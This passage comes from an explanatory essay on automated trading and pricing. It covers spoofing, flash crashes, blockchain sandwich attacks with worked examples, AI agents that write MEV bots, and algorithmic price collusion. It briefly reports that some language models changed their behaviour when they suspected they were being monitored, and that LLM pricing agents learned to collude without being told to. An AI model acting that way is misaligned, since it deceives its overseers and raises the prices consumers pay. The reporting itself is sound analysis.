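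A market's rules also influence the role fast traders play. In mainland China, investors generally cannot resell shares on the day they buy them, which makes it hard to act as a dealer who buys and sells all day. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking High-Frequency Trading Activity in China and Its Effects on Market Quality*, studied the Shenzhen exchange, where congestion at the opening delays data about some shares more than others. When the data arrived faster, fast traders accepted more of the prices others had posted, short-term price swings increased, and those posting prices faced more adverse selection. Prices also became modestly more accurate.

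Ordinary investors there can barely see the activity because their trading apps show a snapshot of the order book only every three to six seconds. In one example from October 2025, the order book for the battery maker CATL changed 22 times in 50 milliseconds. An investor who tapped "buy" in her app might be acting on information that was hundreds of changes old.

### Orders meant to mislead

Unlike a sniper, who profits from a price that is already wrong, a spoofer makes other traders misjudge the price. Suppose the best offer to buy a share is $10.00 and the best offer to sell is $10.02. A spoofer who wants to buy at $10.00 posts a small, genuine order at that price. He also posts orders to sell 50,000 shares at $10.03, $10.04 and $10.05, where nobody is likely to accept them soon. Other traders' programs compare the number of shares for sale with the number wanted and predict that the price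 will fall. One of these programs sells to him at $10.00, and he cancels the large orders. He can then do the same in reverse to sell at a higher price.

Navinder Sarao traded futures on the S&P 500 index of large US companies from his parents' house in west London. He used a customised program that kept large sell orders slightly above the market price and moved them whenever the market moved, so they were unlikely to be filled. According to US regulators, these orders were worth $170 million to $200 million on 6 May 2010, at times more than a fifth of all the sell orders on the book. The program changed them over 19,000 times that day before cancelling them. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 and admitted to gains of at least $12.8 million. In 2020 a judge sentenced him to the time he had already spent in jail and a year of home confinement.

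Many of the traders Sarao deceived were probably faster and far better funded than he was. Their programs relied on the order book, and he could put false information there at almost no cost. A party with an advantage in speed and data can still be deceived.

Spoofing does not require an autonomous program either. In September 2020, JPMorgan Chase agreed to pay US authorities $920 million. Between 2008 and 2016, its traders had placed hundreds of thousands of orders for futures on precious metals and US government bonds, intending to cancel them. The total included a penalty of about $436 million, $172 million in forfeited gains and $312 million in compensation for those who lost money. The compensation is a better guide to the harm than the total, though it covers only the losses that authorities could attribute to the bank.

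A trader may also be able to manipulate a price with real orders. In July 2025 India's securities regulator accused the US trading firm Jane Street of buying bank shares in the morning to push up an index, while holding options that would gain if the index fell, and then selling the shares later in the day. The regulator ordered the firm to deposit about $570 million. Jane Street denied manipulating the market and appealed. The case matters for ordinary participants because many individuals trade these options in India, and most lose money.

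### Two failures and who paid for them

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by several percent in a few minutes and recovered most of the loss within about twenty. In September, US regulators reported that an investment company had started a program to sell 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold in proportion to recent trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and then rapidly passed them to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200. This increased the volume, so the program sold faster, even though few buyers wanted to keep the contracts.

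A five-second automatic pause in trading stopped the fall in the futures market. According to Aldridge's summary of later research, high-frequency traders did not start the crash but made it worse. Sarao's part is harder to judge because, although the authorities said that his orders contributed to the imbalance, he had switched off his program shortly before the steepest part of the fall.

Investors with *stop-loss orders*, which tell a broker to sell if a share falls to a chosen price, were the most exposed. Such an order is meant to limit a loss, but once triggered it may sell at whatever price is available. During the crash, some shares in large companies sold for a cent. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from those just before the fall, but an investor whose $40 share had sold for $20 did not get it back.

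Nobody published an exact total for the losses that remained. Mary Schapiro, who then chaired the US Securities and Exchange Commission, said that the fall had triggered more than $2 billion of individual investors' stop-loss orders. She calculated that if those investors sold at an average of 10% below the day's closing price, they lost more than $200 million.

The failure at Knight Capital on 1 August 2012 had a simpler cause. Knight handled share orders for many retail brokers and had installed new software on its servers, but a technician had failed to install it on one of the eight. The new software reused an old setting, which on that server activated a function Knight had stopped using years earlier. The function did not record when a customer's order had been filled, so it kept sending more orders. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, it made more than four million trades in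 about 45 minutes. Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them.

Knight lost more than $460 million. Its shareholders bore most of the loss. The share price fell by about three-quarters in two days, and a rescue left them owning much less of the company. Investors who sold to Knight at inflated prices gained. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades only in the six stocks whose prices had moved most, so anyone who bought another affected stock at a temporary high got no refund.

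### Simulated traders that learn not to compete

Neither of those programs chose its own strategy, and most of the evidence on trading programs that choose their own comes from simulations. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market in which several speculators know something about what an asset is worth. The speculators were programs that learn by *Q-learning*. Such a program keeps a table with a score for every action in every situation. It usually takes the action with the highest score, sometimes tries another, and adjusts the scores according to the profit it makes.

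Informed traders can make more money if they all trade less. Suppose two traders know that a share is worth $10 more than its price, and each 100 shares bought raise the price by $1. If each trader buys the amount that earns the most given what the other buys, each will buy about 333 shares and make about $1,111. If both buy only 250, the price rises less and each makes $1,250. But either could then make about $1,406 by secretly buying 375. Traders therefore need some reason to forgo the extra profit, and regulators have generally assumed that people must communicate to create such a reason.

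The programs in the simulations earned profits above the competitive level without communicating or being instructed to cooperate. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) describes two ways this happened. In one, which occurred when there was little random trading, the programs learned to limit their buying because buying too much would move the price past a threshold, after which the others would trade aggressively and everyone's profits would fall.

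When there was a lot of random trading, the programs traded cautiously by mistake. Suppose a program buys heavily and loses money because of an unrelated price movement. It gives that action a low score and rarely tries it again, so the score is never corrected. If this happens to all the programs, they all trade cautiously and earn more. Goldstein calls this "artificial stupidity". Between these two levels of random trading, the programs did not collude.

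In both cases the market became less liquid and prices reflected less of what the speculators knew. In the example above, the price rises by about $6.67 when the two traders compete but by only $5 when they hold back. In later work by the same team, programs that could plan ahead learned to push a price beyond its true value and then sell to traders who were following the trend. That strategy is closer to what India's regulator accuses Jane Street of doing, although nobody chose it in the simulations.

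Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" and asks how there can be a secret agreement without an agreement. The objection is fair where each program merely drew the wrong conclusion from its losses. It is weaker where the programs learned to respond to one another's aggressive trading, because cartels discipline their members in the same way. The label matters for the law, but it doesn't change the price that people who trade with the speculators get.

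Results for Q-learning may not carry over to language models. A Q-learning trader starts with an empty or arbitrary table and maximises one number, whereas a language model follows instructions and draws on what it has already learned from human writing. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) compares the two in a price-setting game, though not in a securities market. Two copies of a small DeepSeek model, both instructed to value future profits highly, began to collude steadily after an average of 195 rounds. When one copy faced a Q-learning program instead, steady collusion did not emerge in runs of 1,000 rounds. In some of those runs, the language model wrote that it wanted to keep prices stable, but the Q-learning program could not interpret written text and learned only from prices and profits.

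This result suggests that experiments with identical agents may exaggerate collusion, since a live market is likely to contain a mixture of programs from different firms. These experiments also usually involve very few agents. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) models 100 traders and notes that earlier studies of financial markets typically used fewer than ten, often only two to four. Restraint is harder to maintain in a large group because one newcomer who trades aggressively can take much of the profit.

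Goldstein argues that simulations with AI agents are more reliable guides to real markets than experiments with people, because the agents do not distinguish a simulation from a real market. That is true of Q-learning programs, but what they learn still depends on the rivals, random trading and pricing rule that the researchers chose. Real firms may also differ from the simulation, since a manager might replace a program that kept passing up profitable trades. The argument is weaker for language models. Brunnermeier cites tests in which some of them changed their behaviour when they had information suggesting that someone was monitoring them.

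It is also unclear how many such traders exist. Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, describes autonomous trading as moving from prototypes to early use, and expects most financial agents to work under human supervision in the near term. Goldstein acknowledges that no data exist on which firms use which algorithms, so researchers cannot yet check whether learning traders hold back in real markets as they do in simulated ones. The London message data identified the firm behind every order, but not whether its program was written by hand or had learned its own strategy.

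## Evidence from trading bots on public blockchains

A blockchain is a record of transactions that many independent computers keep in agreement. On a public blockchain, anyone can read the completed trades and many of the orders still waiting, whereas researchers in London needed a regulator's legal powers to see the orders that lost a race. Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, adds a batch of transactions, called a *block*, about every 12 seconds. An order normally waits in a public queue until it is added to a block, and bots can see what a person is about to buy and how much she will spend.

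Places in a block are for sale, so arriving first does not guarantee an earlier one. *Searchers* are traders whose bots look for profitable opportunities among the waiting orders. *Builders* arrange transactions into a proposed block, and searchers pay them for particular positions in it. *Validators* take turns adding the next block, and normally choose the highest-bidding builder's proposal. *EVAGE* (Wen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) explains that a searcher can send a builder a bundle containing its own purchase, someone else's purchase and its own sale. The builder executes all three in that order or none of them, so the searcher takes much less risk than a stock trader who has to get an order in first.

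Philip Daian and colleagues drew attention to this trade in their 2019 paper *Flash Boys 2.0*. They found bots on Ethereum bidding against one another for earlier places in the transaction order. They called the profit from choosing, adding or reordering transactions on a blockchain "miner extractable value", because computers called miners decided the order at the time. Validators have since replaced miners on Ethereum, and the usual name is now *maximal extractable value*, or MEV.

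### How a sandwich attack works

In a *sandwich attack*, a bot buys just before another person's purchase and sells just after it, which makes that person pay more. Most of these attacks take place in *pools*, which do the job that dealers and order books do in the stock market. A pool holds two currencies, and a formula sets the price. In a constant-product pool, ignoring fees, the product of the two quantities stays the same after every trade.

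Suppose a pool holds 1,000 ETH, Ethereum's own currency, and 2,000,000 USDC, a token worth about a dollar. The product of the two amounts is 2 billion, and one ETH costs about 2,000 USDC. A woman spends 100,000 USDC on ETH. The pool now has 2,100,000 USDC, so it must have 2 billion ÷ 2,100,000 = 952.38 ETH to keep the product the same. She receives the other 47.62 ETH, at an average price of 2,100 USDC.

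If a bot sees her order in the queue and spends 100,000 USDC first, this happens instead:

| Step | USDC in the pool | ETH in the pool | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2,000,000 | 1,000.00 | |
| The bot spends 100,000 USDC | 2,100,000 | 952.38 | The bot gets 47.62 ETH |
| The woman spends 100,000 USDC | 2,200,000 | 909.09 | She gets 43.29 ETH |
| The bot sells 47.62 ETH | 2,090,498 | 956.71 | The bot gets 109,502 USDC |

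The bot gains about 9,500 USDC. The woman has 4.33 ETH less than she would have had, worth about as much as the bot's gain. Nobody lied to her, and the pool followed its formula at every step.

She can partly protect herself with a *slippage limit*, the smallest amount of ETH she will accept. If the pool would give her less, her order fails. The attack above cut what she received by 9%, so a limit 1% below the expected 47.62 ETH would have stopped it. But the limit is part of her order, so the bot can read it and make a smaller purchase. If it spends about 10,300 USDC first, she gets exactly 1% less than she expected and the bot gains about 1,050 USDC. She could set a tighter limit, but ordinary trades also move the price, so her order would fail more often, and she usually pays a network fee even when it fails.

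Pool fees protect small trades. If she spent only 1,000 USDC with the same 1% limit, a bot could take at most about 10 USDC from her. To do so, the bot would have to buy and resell about 10,000 USDC worth of ETH, paying about 60 USDC in fees at a typical rate of 0.3% per trade. Bots therefore have most to gain from trades that are large compared with the pool.

### Arbitrage that corrects prices

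A bot can also profit from the woman's order without making her pay more. If nobody attacks her, her purchase raises the pool's price to about 2,205 USDC per ETH, while the price in other markets is still 2,000. An arbitrage bot can buy 47.62 ETH elsewhere for about 95,240 USDC, sell it to the pool for 100,000 and keep the difference of about 4,760. This returns the pool's price to 2,000, so the next buyer does not overpay. The woman paid about 4,760 USDC more than the ETH would have cost her elsewhere, but she would have paid the same amount without the bot.

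Arbitrage can lose money for the people who deposited their currencies in the pool, much as latency arbitrage on exchanges does for slower dealers. When ETH rises on other markets, the pool keeps selling it at the old price until bots have bought enough to correct the price.

Arbitrage keeps prices on different blockchains close together. *When AI Agents Meet MEV* (Ye, Xu and Wu, 2026) compares 23,000 trades on Ethereum and two chains built on top of it, Arbitrum and Base. The price of ETH differed by an average of 0.044% between Ethereum and Arbitrum and 0.013% between Arbitrum and Base, or $4.40 and $1.30 on a $10,000 trade. The first average comes from only 28 minutes of trading, but the second covers five days and hardly changed from day to day.

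Totals for MEV usually mix arbitrage with attacks. In a 2025 analysis, the European Securities and Markets Authority treated arbitrage as potentially useful to markets and sandwich attacks as harmful to users. Kaihua Qin, Liyi Zhou and Arthur Gervais measured them separately on Ethereum between December 2018 and August 2021. Of about $540 million in MEV, $277 million came from arbitrage, $174 million from sandwich attacks and the rest from closing out loans whose collateral had lost value. Wen and colleagues put MEV on Ethereum at billions of dollars a year, but that figure covers every kind of MEV and everyone who takes a share, so it does not measure users' losses.

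### What the attacks cost users

In *No Place to Hide*, Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues (2026) searched six blockchains for sandwich attacks between July 2023 and June 2026. They looked at orders that should have been hard to attack because users had sent them privately or because the chain's design limits who can see or overtake them. An ordinary bot that buys and sells all day will sometimes trade on both sides of a stranger's order by chance, so the researchers counted a bot only if it had made at least 100 sandwiches, at least 60% of those sandwiches had been profitable, and sandwiches made up at least a quarter of its trades.

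| Blockchain | Attacks | Bots | Profit before fees | Share spent on fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solana | 28.0 million | 8,631 | $383.4 million | 10% |
| Tron | 38,567 | 12 | $901,000 | 29% |
| Ethereum | 30,607 | 7 | $622,000 | 59% |
| Base | 1,889 | 4 | $3,000 | 20% |

The study found no sandwich bots on Arbitrum or on Monad, which had been running for less than a year. Elsewhere, the bots kept about $346 million after fees, nearly all of it on Solana, where they still made about 20,000 attacks a day in the last months of the study. The Ethereum row leaves out attacks on orders in the public queue, so it greatly understates what sandwich bots take there.

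*How to Serve Your Sandwich?* (2026) shows why the filter matters. It examined chains built on top of Ethereum from January to September 2025 and found that most trades that looked like sandwiches made a small loss. These were also a tiny fraction of the bots' activity, so most were probably accidental. Heimbach and colleagues' results for Arbitrum and Base agree with this. On Solana, by contrast, 88% of the attacks were profitable.

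The number of people affected is unknown because Heimbach and colleagues count transactions, and one person can make many. On Solana, 36% of the attacks also had more than one order between the bot's two trades, and the bot may have been targeting only one of them. Users of trading apps suffered most. From spring 2025 onwards, customers of one app, Axiom, accounted for more than 37% of the victims on Solana, at least 13 times their share of trading. That ratio falls by about half when the researchers count only attacks with a single victim. Part of the remaining difference may arise because Axiom's customers prefer obscure tokens, which trade in small pools.

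*Sandwiched and Silent* (Mancino and Rezzoli, 2025) provides the best evidence on the loss per victim, using private orders on Ethereum in November and December 2024. Victims lost about $409,000 over 3,126 transactions, an average of $131 per transaction, and the attackers made about $294,000. One address suffered 28 attacks. The London races cost all investors a little through the spread, whereas a sandwich attack takes its whole profit from the people it hits, who may lose 1% of a trade or more.

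Outside Solana, very few operators run these bots. The seven bots on Ethereum hardly ever overlapped, and most replaced the previous one within a week. Their code and history suggest that one operator controlled them all. On Tron, nine of the twelve bots received their first funds from the same wallet, and no two of the nine ever attacked the same pool.

When more bots compete, more of their profit goes to fees, but none of it returns to their victims. Ethereum occasionally discards a block after other computers have seen it, which reveals any private orders inside. Some of these orders then also enter the public queue, where every bot can find them. Only the few bots that monitor discarded blocks find the rest. The median attack on an order outside the public queue earned $37 after fees, and fees took 11% of total profits. On orders that had entered the public queue, the median attack earned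 one cent after fees, and fees took 76% of total profits. Budish, Cramton and Shim's model predicts that competition has much the same effect on stock exchanges.

### When the bots were the victims

In April 2023 two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, took about $25 million from sandwich bots in 12 seconds. *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal* (Chowdhary 2026) describes how. The brothers placed eight bait orders, and the bots built sandwiches around them. A *relay*, a service that passes blocks from builders to validators, was supposed to keep the block's contents secret until the validator had signed a valid summary of it. The brothers' validator signed a summary with two important fields set to zero. The relay did not check those fields, so it released the contents, and the brothers replaced some of the transactions with their own. In an example that prosecutors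 showed at trial, a bot had paid $2.3 million for tokens worth $8.25. The bot could expect a profit only if the bait order and its own sale followed as planned.

Prosecutors charged the brothers in May 2024 with wire fraud, conspiracy to commit wire fraud and conspiracy to commit money laundering. Each count carried up to 20 years in prison. In *Two Brothers Arrested for Attacking Ethereum Blockchain and Stealing $25M in Cryptocurrency*, the U.S. Department of Justice accused them of tampering with the process by which Ethereum validates transactions. It also alleged that they had studied their victims' trading habits, set up shell companies and searched online for information about the crimes in the indictment. Their lawyers argued that the strategy was legitimate.

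People might understandably consider the bots fair targets, because their owners made money by rearranging transactions around other people's orders and lost money when someone did the same to them. How bad the brothers' conduct seems also depends on how one describes the victims. Axios' *DOJ busts two brothers for complex $25M Ethereum exploit* (2024) called them traders using bots to make arbitrage trades, which makes them sound more deserving of protection than calling them sandwich attackers would.

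The trial ended in November 2025 without a verdict because the jury could not agree. On 16 November 2026 Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted both brothers on all counts. Wire fraud requires a false statement that matters to its recipient, and she found that the zeros "had no effect on the behavior of its recipient", because the relay never read them. She called Ethereum "a trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use". The case is closed and there will be no retrial.

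According to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*, the judge said the only question was whether the evidence could support fraud and the related charges. She did not decide whether the brothers' conduct was right or whether they had broken some other law. She also noted that they had not traded on a regulated market with rules against what they did. Navinder Sarao, by contrast, traded on a market that banned spoofing, and other traders' programs reacted to his false orders.

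The ruling does little to help the woman in the pool example. A sandwich bot doesn't need to make false statements, so a fraud charge against its owner would probably be harder to prove than the one that failed here. But other trial judges don't have to follow the decision, and a law against market manipulation might cover conduct that fraud law does not.

### AI agents that write the bots

Most MEV bots follow fixed rules that skilled engineers wrote. Wen and colleagues built EVAGE, a system in which AI agents write the bots. One agent coordinates three others, which write the code for collecting blockchain data, planning a trade and testing it on a copy of the chain. When a test fails, the coordinator sends the error to whichever agent can fix it. The agents use OpenAI's GPT-5.4 model and take no part in the trading, because a language model would respond too slowly. The finished bots run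 without one, and in constant-product pools most plan a trade in less than 10 milliseconds.

The researchers tested the bots on more than 1.5 million past blocks from each of Ethereum, Base and BNB Smart Chain, from February to August 2025. The agents reproduced six known strategies from published papers and then produced five variants of their own. The agents adapted all eleven to two other types of pool, and moved six strategies to BNB Smart Chain and two to Base. Using the model cost less than $60, and the slowest move to BNB Smart Chain took 2.4 hours.

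Each variant kept the steps of a known strategy and only searched harder for the most profitable trade size. Wen and colleagues report that this raised revenue by anywhere from 2% to a factor of 16, but in some kinds of pool a variant did worse than the original. One sandwich variant tried to take so much that it exceeded its victims' slippage limits, which cancelled their orders. It made six profitable attacks, compared with 100 for the original.

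Most of the profit in the study's main example also comes from how the researchers valued the trade. After someone sold a large amount of ETH, the improved bot bought 733 ETH for 1.9 million USDC, an average of about $2,597 each, and appeared to make 71 ETH. The researchers valued the purchase at the day's price, about $2,876, but the pool's price just before the sale was about $2,596. At that price, the bot would have roughly broken even.

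All the revenue figures are upper limits, because the tests assume unlimited capital, no rival bots and no payments to builders. Real bots on Ethereum spent more than half their profits on fees even when attacking private orders. The study is therefore better evidence of what a bot costs to build than of what it would earn. Wen and colleagues hope that cheap bots will let small searchers compete with the few firms that dominate the business. That would spread the profits among more people, but users would lose just as much, and possibly more if new bots attacked trades that nobody attacks today.

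### AI agents as targets

An agent that trades on a blockchain can also be exploited. Stock exchanges can cancel trades after a crash, but nobody can normally reverse a completed blockchain transaction. Algithami (2026) argues in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* that agents must therefore treat the public queue of pending transactions as hostile.

Ye and colleagues study agents in both roles. Their agent looks for price differences between blockchains and learns which routes are usually profitable. It made an average of $2,627 over 180 simulated days, about 11% more than standard methods. However, a simple rule that took whichever route looked best each day beat it in 43 of 100 runs.

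They then simulated an agent that makes a trade of about $10,000 at regular intervals, and an attacker that watches its last 20 trades. When the agent followed its rule exactly, the attacker predicted the time and route of the next trade every time. Moderate random changes to the timing, size and route cut the attacker's success to 54%, and larger ones cut it to 16% but also reduced the agent's profit. This is a simple form of asymmetric understanding that puts the agent at a disadvantage.

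Attackers can also exploit transfers between chains. Ye and colleagues cite a finding that arbitrage takes an average of 242 seconds when a trader has to move currency between chains, compared with 9 seconds when the trader already holds currency on both. The transfer is public, so a bot can guess what the agent will buy when the money arrives and buy it first. Another study they cite found that attackers took $5.27 million in two months through sandwich attacks across chains.

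But the simulated agent follows a fixed rule, and a language model that reconsiders each trade may be harder to predict. Most agents' transactions are also too small to be worth attacking. By early 2026, AI agents had made more than 140 million payments on blockchains, totalling $43 million, an average of about 31 cents each.

Heimbach and colleagues did find a bot that attacked trades by predicting them. In early 2025, three wallets on Base made more than 230 purchases, spending a similar amount on a different token about every two minutes. The bot began buying each token shortly before the wallets did and selling it shortly after, probably without seeing any of the orders in advance. Only about half of its 239 attacks succeeded, and it made $206 before fees.

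## Evidence from automated pricing and ticket buying

Shops, landlords and ticket brokers seldom leave public records like those on a blockchain, and they rarely disclose how their software works. Evidence of its effect on consumers comes mostly from simulations, court papers and prices that outsiders have collected.

### Software that learns not to undercut

Suppose two petrol stations stand on the same road. If one cuts its price by a cent, it wins customers until the other notices and does the same. If software matches every cut within minutes, a station gains almost nothing by cutting, so both can keep their prices high without discussing it.

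Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether programs could learn this on their own. They used Q-learning, the same trial-and-error method as the simulated share traders. Two programs each sold a product that cost $1 to make. In every round, both chose from 15 prices at the same time, based only on what each had charged in the previous round. Competing sellers would charge about $1.47 and a monopolist about $1.92. The programs were not given these two prices and could not communicate.

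The researchers measured the result as a *profit gain*:

Δ = (π − π<sub>N</sub>) / (π<sub>M</sub> − π<sub>N</sub>)

Here π is the average profit per firm once the programs' behavior has stabilized, π<sub>N</sub> is the profit under competition, and π<sub>M</sub> the profit if the firms acted together as a monopoly. The measure is 0 under full competition and 1 under a perfect cartel. The programs averaged between 0.7 and 0.9, depending on how quickly they learned and how much they experimented.

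To check whether the high prices were a mistake, as they were for some of the simulated traders, the researchers waited until the programs had settled down and then forced one to cut its price for a single round. If both had been charging $1.78, the other program typically cut its own price to about $1.54. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. The program forced to cut its price lost 3% to 4% of its long-run profit. Programs with no memory of past prices, which could not punish anyone, priced almost competitively. These results are good evidence that the threat of punishment kept prices high.

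Extra competitors reduced the profit gain less than one might hope, from 0.85 with two sellers to 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four.

The weak point of this evidence is that, with typical settings, the programs took about 850,000 rounds to settle, which is 97 years if a shop changes its prices every hour. They began raising prices much sooner, and a firm could train its program in a simulation first. But a real market would change many times before two such programs had finished learning about each other.

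Experiments with language models weaken this objection. In 2024 Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer put agents based on GPT-4 into much the same simulated market, and prices rose well above the competitive level within 300 rounds. Prices were higher when the instructions stressed long-run profit than when they reminded the agent that undercutting a rival sells more units. Neither version asked for collusion, and a shopkeeper could easily write the first without meaning any harm. However, these agents were all copies of one model, and the earlier contest between a DeepSeek model and a Q-learning program suggests that different kinds of software collude less readily with each other.

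### German petrol stations

German petrol stations must report their price changes to a public database, which makes their pricing unusually easy to study. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used these data in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, the first study of what happened when a whole market began to adopt pricing software.

The stations did not disclose when they adopted the pricing software, so the researchers looked for sudden changes in behaviour. They tracked how often each station changed its price, how fast it reacted to rivals, and how it responded to the price of crude oil and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of the four measures had their sharpest shifts within the same four weeks. About a fifth of stations qualified. Most of the shifts came in the summer of 2017, around the time the software went on general sale.

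A station might adopt new software just as its business was about to improve for some other reason. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from how widely its brand had adopted the software, since a head office may help pay for it. This method works only if the brand's decision affects a station's margin only through the software. If a brand also changed its loyalty scheme at the same time, for example, the comparison would be unreliable.

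Clark and Ershov's *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2023) reports that adopting pricing algorithms raised a petrol station's margin, the gap between its selling price and its costs, by about 15%. In places with only two or three stations, margins were almost 40% higher where all of them had adopted than where none had. Where only some had adopted, margins did not rise. If a station earns 8 cents a litre, a 40% increase adds 3.2 cents, or €1.60 on a 50-litre tank.

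This pattern is more informative than the average because software that only predicted demand better should also help a station with no rivals nearby, but those stations gained much less. Once every station in a small market had adopted the software, each became more likely to answer a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price increase. This behavior looks a lot like the punishment in the simulations.

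The size of the effect is less certain than the pattern. The team's earlier estimates were 9% for the average station and 28% for two-station markets where both stations adopted the software. The data also don't show whether neighbouring stations bought the same software. If they did, one supplier may have been coordinating them, perhaps unintentionally. Otherwise, separate programs may have learned on their own to compete less, which would be harder to prevent.

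Competition law in most countries prohibits agreements between rivals, so a station that installs such software on its own does nothing illegal. Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities could test pricing programs in simulated markets and flag any that punish price cuts. But an honest competitor also matches a rival's lower price, so a test would have to check what the program does afterwards, in particular whether it returns to a high price as soon as its rival does.

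### Landlords who shared data through RealPage

American landlords were connected more directly, through software that recommends rents, sold by the Texas company RealPage. A landlord with ten empty flats might normally cut the rent to fill them. But if the software has confidential records showing that nearby buildings are full and their tenants are renewing at higher rents, it can recommend waiting for tenants who will pay the current rent.

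In August 2024, the US government sued RealPage, a company that Newsday described as giving landlords daily recommendations. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), two of RealPage's products used competing landlords' private data on new leases, renewal offers and expected vacancies. The software also had "guardrails", rules that overrode its normal recommendations in ways that tended to push rents up. RealPage denied wrongdoing but agreed to a settlement in November 2025, which a federal judge approved the following May (Dixon, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, 2026). RealPage had to change its software but did not have to pay damages.

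| Practice | New limit | What the settlement still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Recommending a rent | No private data from competing landlords | Public data and the landlord's own records. A building with too little history may borrow data from a different urban area |
| Training the software | Private data must be at least a year old and not from a current lease | Older leases, including those of competitors |
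| Estimating local effects | Existing models may not look at areas smaller than a state, and future ones trained on private data may not look at areas smaller than the country | Broader models |
| Limiting price changes | Limits must apply equally to increases and decreases, and each landlord must set its own | Automatic acceptance of recommended rents, on terms each landlord chooses |
| Surveying the market | No new surveys of competitors' private data | Limited use of surveys from before 30 September 2024 |

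A monitor will check compliance for three years. Writing in Common Dreams, Lee Hepner, a lawyer at the American Economic Liberties Project, called the settlement a sham because firms can also fix prices with public data. The German study partly supports this objection, since the stations' prices were public and margins still rose. The settlement stops landlords from pooling private data, but it would not stop separate programs from learning to punish one another's price cuts. New York went further in 2025 by banning the use of software that combines several landlords' data to set rents, even if the data are public. RealPage sued to block the law.

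Tenants also sued, and about 40 property companies agreed to pay a total of $359.9 million while denying the allegations, according to the official claims website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. Strupp's *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (2026) reports that the court approved the payments in October 2026. Tenants who rented flats covered by the software between October 2018 and November 2025 can apply for payment. A separate lawsuit by several states continues after a court refused RealPage's request to dismiss it, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage* (2026).

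How much tenants lost is still in dispute. ProPublica, whose 2022 investigation prompted the lawsuits, cites prosecutors' example of a landlord who raised rents by more than 25% within 11 months of adopting the software. That one example is weak evidence, because rents rose quickly across much of the country in those years. The company says its use of data led to lower rents and fewer vacancies. The economists Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim compared buildings that used such software with others and estimated that coordination added about $25 a month to rents. In December 2024 the White House Council of Economic Advisers put the cost at $70 a month, or $3.8 billion in 2023. If the higher estimate is right, the settlement fund covers less than a tenth of one year's losses.

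### Prices based on personal data

Collusion raises prices for all buyers, whereas *surveillance pricing* uses a person's data to decide what price or offer that person sees. A seller that knows a customer's location, shopping history and habits can estimate the most she would pay, while she has no similar data about the seller.

In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published early findings from a study of firms that supply pricing tools and advice. Documents from six of these firms described tools that could use a shopper's location, browsing history, abandoned carts and mouse movements. The suppliers had at least 250 clients, from grocers to clothing shops. The findings show that the tools exist and that retailers buy services from the firms that make them, but not how many retailers charged two people different prices for the same thing or how much anyone overpaid.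 To protect business secrets, the staff used invented examples, such as a new parent who sees more expensive baby thermometers first. Two of the five commissioners objected to publishing before the study was complete.

In the Instacart tests of December 2025, which measured actual prices, volunteers saw different prices for the same eggs. About three-quarters of the products checked had more than one price, and the total for an identical basket differed by about 7% on average. Consumer Reports calculated that differences of this size could amount to $1,200 a year for a family of four. But a family would lose that much only if it kept getting the high prices. Instacart said it assigned prices at random, in which case the differences would even out over many purchases. If prices were based on personal data instead, the same family could get the high price every time.

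Economists often defend personal prices by arguing that they help poorer buyers. Suppose an online course costs almost nothing to supply, and seven people would pay up to $30 for it while three poorer people would pay only $12. A seller limited to one price will charge $30 and earn $210, because charging $12 would bring in only $120. The three poorer people then don't take the course. If the seller can recognise them, it can offer them the course for $10 and still charge the others $30, so that three more people take the course and nobody is worse off.

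The effect of personal prices depends on what the seller would otherwise have charged. If five people would pay $20 and five would pay $12, a single price of $12 brings in the most revenue, and everyone buys. With personal prices, the seller can charge the first five up to $20, while the other five gain nothing.

In an experiment published in 2023, Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra tested personalized pricing with the recruitment website ZipRecruiter. Personalized prices raised the company's profit by 19% compared with the most profitable single price, and more than 60% of customers paid less. Customers as a group were still worse off, because the minority who paid more lost more in total than the others gained. The customers were businesses advertising jobs, so the experiment doesn't show whether poor households would pay less.

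The people charged more may well not be richer, because a person can be willing to pay a high price for reasons other than wealth. In 2012 the Wall Street Journal found that the office-supply chain Staples showed lower prices online to people who lived near a competitor's shop. Areas that got the discounts had higher average incomes than areas that did not. This could happen without Staples knowing anyone's income, because it charged more where customers had fewer alternatives, and those customers were often poorer. A student discount avoids this problem because being a student goes with having little money, and the student knows she is getting the discount.

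New York was the first state to require a warning when algorithms use personal data to set prices. Since November 2025, most businesses that set prices this way have had to display the words "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data", or face a penalty of up to $1,000 per violation. A federal judge had earlier rejected a retailers' association's claim that the law violated free speech. A shopper who sees the warning knows that her price is personal, but not whether her neighbour pays less. She can try another seller if there is one.

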